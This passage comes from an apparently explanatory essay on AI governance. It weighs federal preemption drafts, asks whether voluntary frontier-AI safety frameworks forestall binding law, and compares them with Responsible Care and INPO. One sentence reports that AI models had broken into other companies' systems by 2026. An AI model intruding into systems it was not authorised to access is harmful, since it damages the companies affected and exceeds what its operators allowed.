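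Members of Congress have drafted bills that would do this, though none of the drafts has become law:

| Draft | What it would do about safety | What it would do to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| House, June 2026 | Write existing federal AI programmes into law | Override state AI laws for three years |
| Senate, September 2026 | Create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Override state AI laws |

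The House draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would preempt state laws for three years, nearly as long as the voluntary frameworks have existed. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes its main provisions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

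The Senate draft offers much more in return. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and federal power to stop a model's release. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state that power. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk might reasonably trade both state laws for a federal law that lets officials block a dangerous model, provided they are willing to do so.

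In the longer term, overriding state laws would also stop states from experimenting with new safeguards, and it might make a weak federal standard the most that any state could require. New York could improve on California's incident deadline because it was free to write its own law, and another state could now add a safeguard that neither requires. Conflicting rules also seem to be less of a problem for frontier models than for AI in general, because New York deliberately aligned its law with California's.

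Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants any federal law to mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes letting companies escape liability for harm simply by complying with the law. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions. He would let federal law override state law on ordinary subjects such as deepfakes and content labels, but for frontier models he would accept at most a very narrow override, limited to the specific things the federal law covers.

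Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of inaction. Until Congress acts, American developers' main legal duties on catastrophic risk will come from the states and, for models they offer in Europe, from the AI Act.

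## Whether self-regulation delays binding rules

Voluntary frameworks might also make laws harder to pass, because legislators may see less need to act on a danger that companies seem to have under control.

Suppose a senator is considering a bill that would let the government block dangerous AI models. Her staff tell her that the main developers already test for the dangers and have promised safeguards, so she works on housing instead and the bill dies. The frameworks have then made the world more dangerous only if she would otherwise have backed the bill, it would have passed with her support, and the law would have removed more risk than the frameworks do, including through any weaker laws they inspire.

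The senator might drop the bill because she overestimates what the frameworks do. For example, she may not know that a company can rewrite its promise to pause. Critics call this false assurance. She might also drop it because of substitution, meaning that she understands exactly what the frameworks do and concludes that the bill would add too little to justify a long fight with the industry. Better information would correct false assurance but wouldn't prevent substitution, and substitution isn't always bad for the public.

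### Warnings in 2023

Commenting on Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* in 2023, Wasil worried mainly that policymakers would come away with a "misleadingly positive impression" of the frameworks. He thought METR, Anthropic and Hubinger had all described them too optimistically, and that officials who read only these public texts wouldn't realise how much the companies had left to work out later.

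Wasil also thought advocates were hurting the chances of stronger measures by implying that people who wanted a moratorium were unrealistic. A strong law becomes less likely when respected groups call it unrealistic. He would have been more sympathetic if advocates had said they'd welcome a moratorium, a licensing system or a federal agency to monitor the risks, and had offered frameworks as something useful in the meantime. Some people suspected advocates of deliberately trying to dilute the debate, but he wasn't convinced.

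Another commenter objected to the name, comparing it to a "responsible fishing policy", which implies that fishing will continue. He worried that companies would reinterpret their promises when it mattered and proceed with the government's backing, because they would seem to be doing everything reasonable.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano wrote that he expected frameworks to make effective regulation more likely, and that he would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought they made it harder. Apart from the testbed argument, he thought frameworks would make the idea of serious precautions more respectable. He said he wasn't an expert on policy but had the impression that people who knew more about it broadly agreed. He also thought it would be bad if the word "responsible" gave people a false sense of security.

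In October 2023, METR clarified that RSPs were no substitute for regulation. This shows that readers foresaw the misunderstanding within a month, but not that it had misled any policymaker. Such a clarification can reduce false assurance among people who read it. It does nothing to stop frameworks from displacing laws, because a senator can accept that frameworks aren't meant to replace a law and still decide that the law is no longer worth pursuing.

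### How companies can forestall a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how voluntary action can substitute for regulation. In the model, polluting companies can clean up voluntarily before the public decides whether to campaign for regulation. Campaigning takes time and money, because people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby against the industry. Companies can therefore clean up less than a law would require and still do enough that a campaign is not worthwhile for the public.

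For example, suppose a law would be worth 15 to the public, and a campaign that is sure to win it would cost the public 10. The public would campaign and end up with 5. If the companies first take a voluntary step worth 6, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public would not campaign. It would get 6 instead of 5, and the companies would avoid the stricter law.

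A 1998 draft of the paper proves a more general version of this result. Maxwell and colleagues show that when companies forestall regulation, both they and the public gain, provided that one side's lobbying doesn't greatly change how effective the other side's lobbying is. But the public in their model knows how much harm the pollution does. If people misjudge the danger or the voluntary step, they can lose a lot:

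| | Real value of the law | Value people expect from the law | Real value of the step | Value people expect from the step | Public gets without the step | Public gets with the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judge correctly | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| False assurance | 15 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| People underrate the danger | 40 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 30 | 6 |

Catastrophic risk from AI could easily be like the last row, because nobody has lived through such a catastrophe, the tests for biological dangers are ambiguous, and experts disagree widely about the risk. People might also overrate the danger, in which case a voluntary step could save them from a pointless campaign. But even if there is no danger at all, a needless campaign wastes only 10, plus any damage the law itself does, while there is no comparable limit on what people lose if the danger is much greater than they think.

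However, a voluntary step can prevent a campaign only if people would otherwise have started one. In the example, the step changes whether people campaign only if they think the law is worth between 10 and 16. Below 10, they wouldn't campaign anyway, so whatever the step achieves is a gain. Above 16, they campaign despite the step.

Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Wasil was about where public demand stood relative to this range, and neither had a way to measure that demand. Christiano said he had mostly seen people discuss voluntary frameworks where the likely alternative was less action, not more, which puts demand below 10. Wasil thought people were wildly underestimating how much the set of politically acceptable ideas could shift, so demand might soon rise.

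Demand for regulation was much stronger by the autumn of 2026 than in 2023, after AI models had broken into other companies' systems. Stronger demand makes a voluntary arrangement more likely to forestall a law. The White House Accord is the obvious candidate to do so, although California's legislators had treated voluntary frameworks as a reason to pass a law.

The model also assumes that companies can't reverse a voluntary step, for instance because they have already built cleaner factories, but AI companies can reverse theirs. Suppose they cut the step from 6 to 3 once the campaigners have disbanded. The law would then add 12, enough to justify a new campaign if people notice the change and can still organise for 10. Otherwise, the public is left with 3, less than it would have got by campaigning at the start.

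Evidence from pollution suggests that companies do more voluntarily when they fear regulation. Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time, and whose US releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of industrial output, even after the researchers accounted for income, population and the possibility that pollution affects membership. This fits the model, though it doesn't prove that fear of regulation caused the cuts. If the model is right, continued campaigning for a law should lead to better voluntary frameworks.

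### Responsible Care

A voluntary programme can also reassure people without improving much. The best-studied case is the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

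Responsible Care had much in common with today's AI frameworks. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but didn't say how far pollution had to fall, so each company set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and during the programme's first decade the association never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". According to a 1990 article cited by Maxwell and colleagues, Union Carbide had already used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

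In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used the emissions reports that American plants must file by law, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore give false assurance by truthfully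 reporting a large drop in its pollution, even if the programme had contributed nothing.

Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have had more effect on companies outside it, perhaps by drawing attention to them. If so, a voluntary programme can do some good even without changing its members.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study, was more negative. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, while pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. Because companies choose whether to join, the researchers tried to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between companies, for example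 by using membership of the trade association before the programme existed.

The programme did better on accidents. Estimates for the same period suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the statistical method. One possible reason is that an explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from its pollution falls on its neighbours. An AI company may likewise be quicker to prevent a failure that disrupts its own business than one that mainly hurts other people.

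The obvious remedy for weak self-assessment is to bring in outside auditors, and the association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Two studies compared members with non-members before and after the change:

| | Plants | Period | Effect of certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 821 | 1996–2010 | None that the researchers could detect |
| Accidents | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Not statistically significant |

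The emissions result comes from Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, and the accident result from Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect, but the results are still a reason to doubt that auditors alone can make an ineffective voluntary scheme work.

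None of this research shows that Responsible Care delayed a law. The studies measured pollution and accidents, and nobody knows what legislators would have done without the programme.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry had more success. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. According to Oil & Gas Journal, around 2011 its inspectors visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, and each inspection lasted five to six weeks.

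INPO keeps its reports confidential but can put a lot of pressure on a company that does badly. A presentation published by CSIS, a think tank, describes follow-up that can reach the company's board, change its leadership or lead to a shutdown. Ellis lists numerical grades and insurance rates among INPO's tools. Some members challenged the institute during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

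Companies don't usually invite their competitors to inspect them so thoroughly. According to a document published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry recognised that one company's actions affect all the others. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO does a better job than the NRC, points to a financial reason. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, nuclear plant owners in effect insure one another, so a careful company can end up paying for a careless one's accident. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get.

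INPO can also rely on the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. They quote the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet" and considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They also note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry and that regulation limited competition between them.

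The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care, because there are no similar American plants outside the institute to compare with its members. INPO's history also can't show whether self-regulation delays a law, since nuclear plants already had a federal regulator, the NRC, when the industry founded the institute. INPO and the NRC have worked alongside each other ever since, and together they prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

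After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a US government commission considered a similar body for the oil industry. Its co-chairman Bill Reilly said any such organisation would come on top of strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The commission's final report called self-policing "an important supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Elsewhere, Oil & Gas Journal warned that the nuclear model would suit oil less well, partly because oil companies would worry about antitrust law and about revealing their secrets. AI companies have both problems too.

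### How frontier AI compares in 2026

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* sets out what King thinks effective programmes have in common. They rely on pressure from campaigning groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and they check compliance clearly and impartially. Frontier AI has some of these features, but mostly in a weaker form than the nuclear industry:

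| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for falling short | Expulsion, which the association didn't use in the first decade | Worse insurance terms, and pressure that can lead to a shutdown | Bad publicity, and modest fines in California for breaking a published framework |
| Outside inspection | Not required | Every two years | At some companies, with their permission |
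| Shared cost of an accident | Damage to the industry's reputation | Damage to reputation and shared liability | Damage to the industry's reputation |
| Regulator in the background | Enforced pollution laws but not the codes | Can order a shutdown | The EU can order a company to withdraw a model; no US safety regulator can |

American officials have other powers, such as export controls, but no federal agency is responsible for inspecting frontier models and shutting down unsafe ones. An evaluator who finds a serious problem therefore has no agency comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report it to.

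Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has only a few companies, which makes it easier for them to watch one another. But AI companies compete much harder than nuclear companies do. Shared liability would give them a stronger reason to care about each other's safety. Suppose five developers had to split the cost of any accident equally. Each would owe $10 billion for a $50 billion accident, even if it had been careful. If inspections cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 2% to 1%, each company would save $100 million a year on average and would have good reason to insist that its rivals accept them.

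Such a scheme would need a law, because a careless company would have little reason to join voluntarily. It would also work poorly for the worst catastrophes. Once the damage is large enough to bankrupt all five companies, they would pay no more if it were ten times larger, so liability gives them no additional reason to prevent the larger catastrophe.
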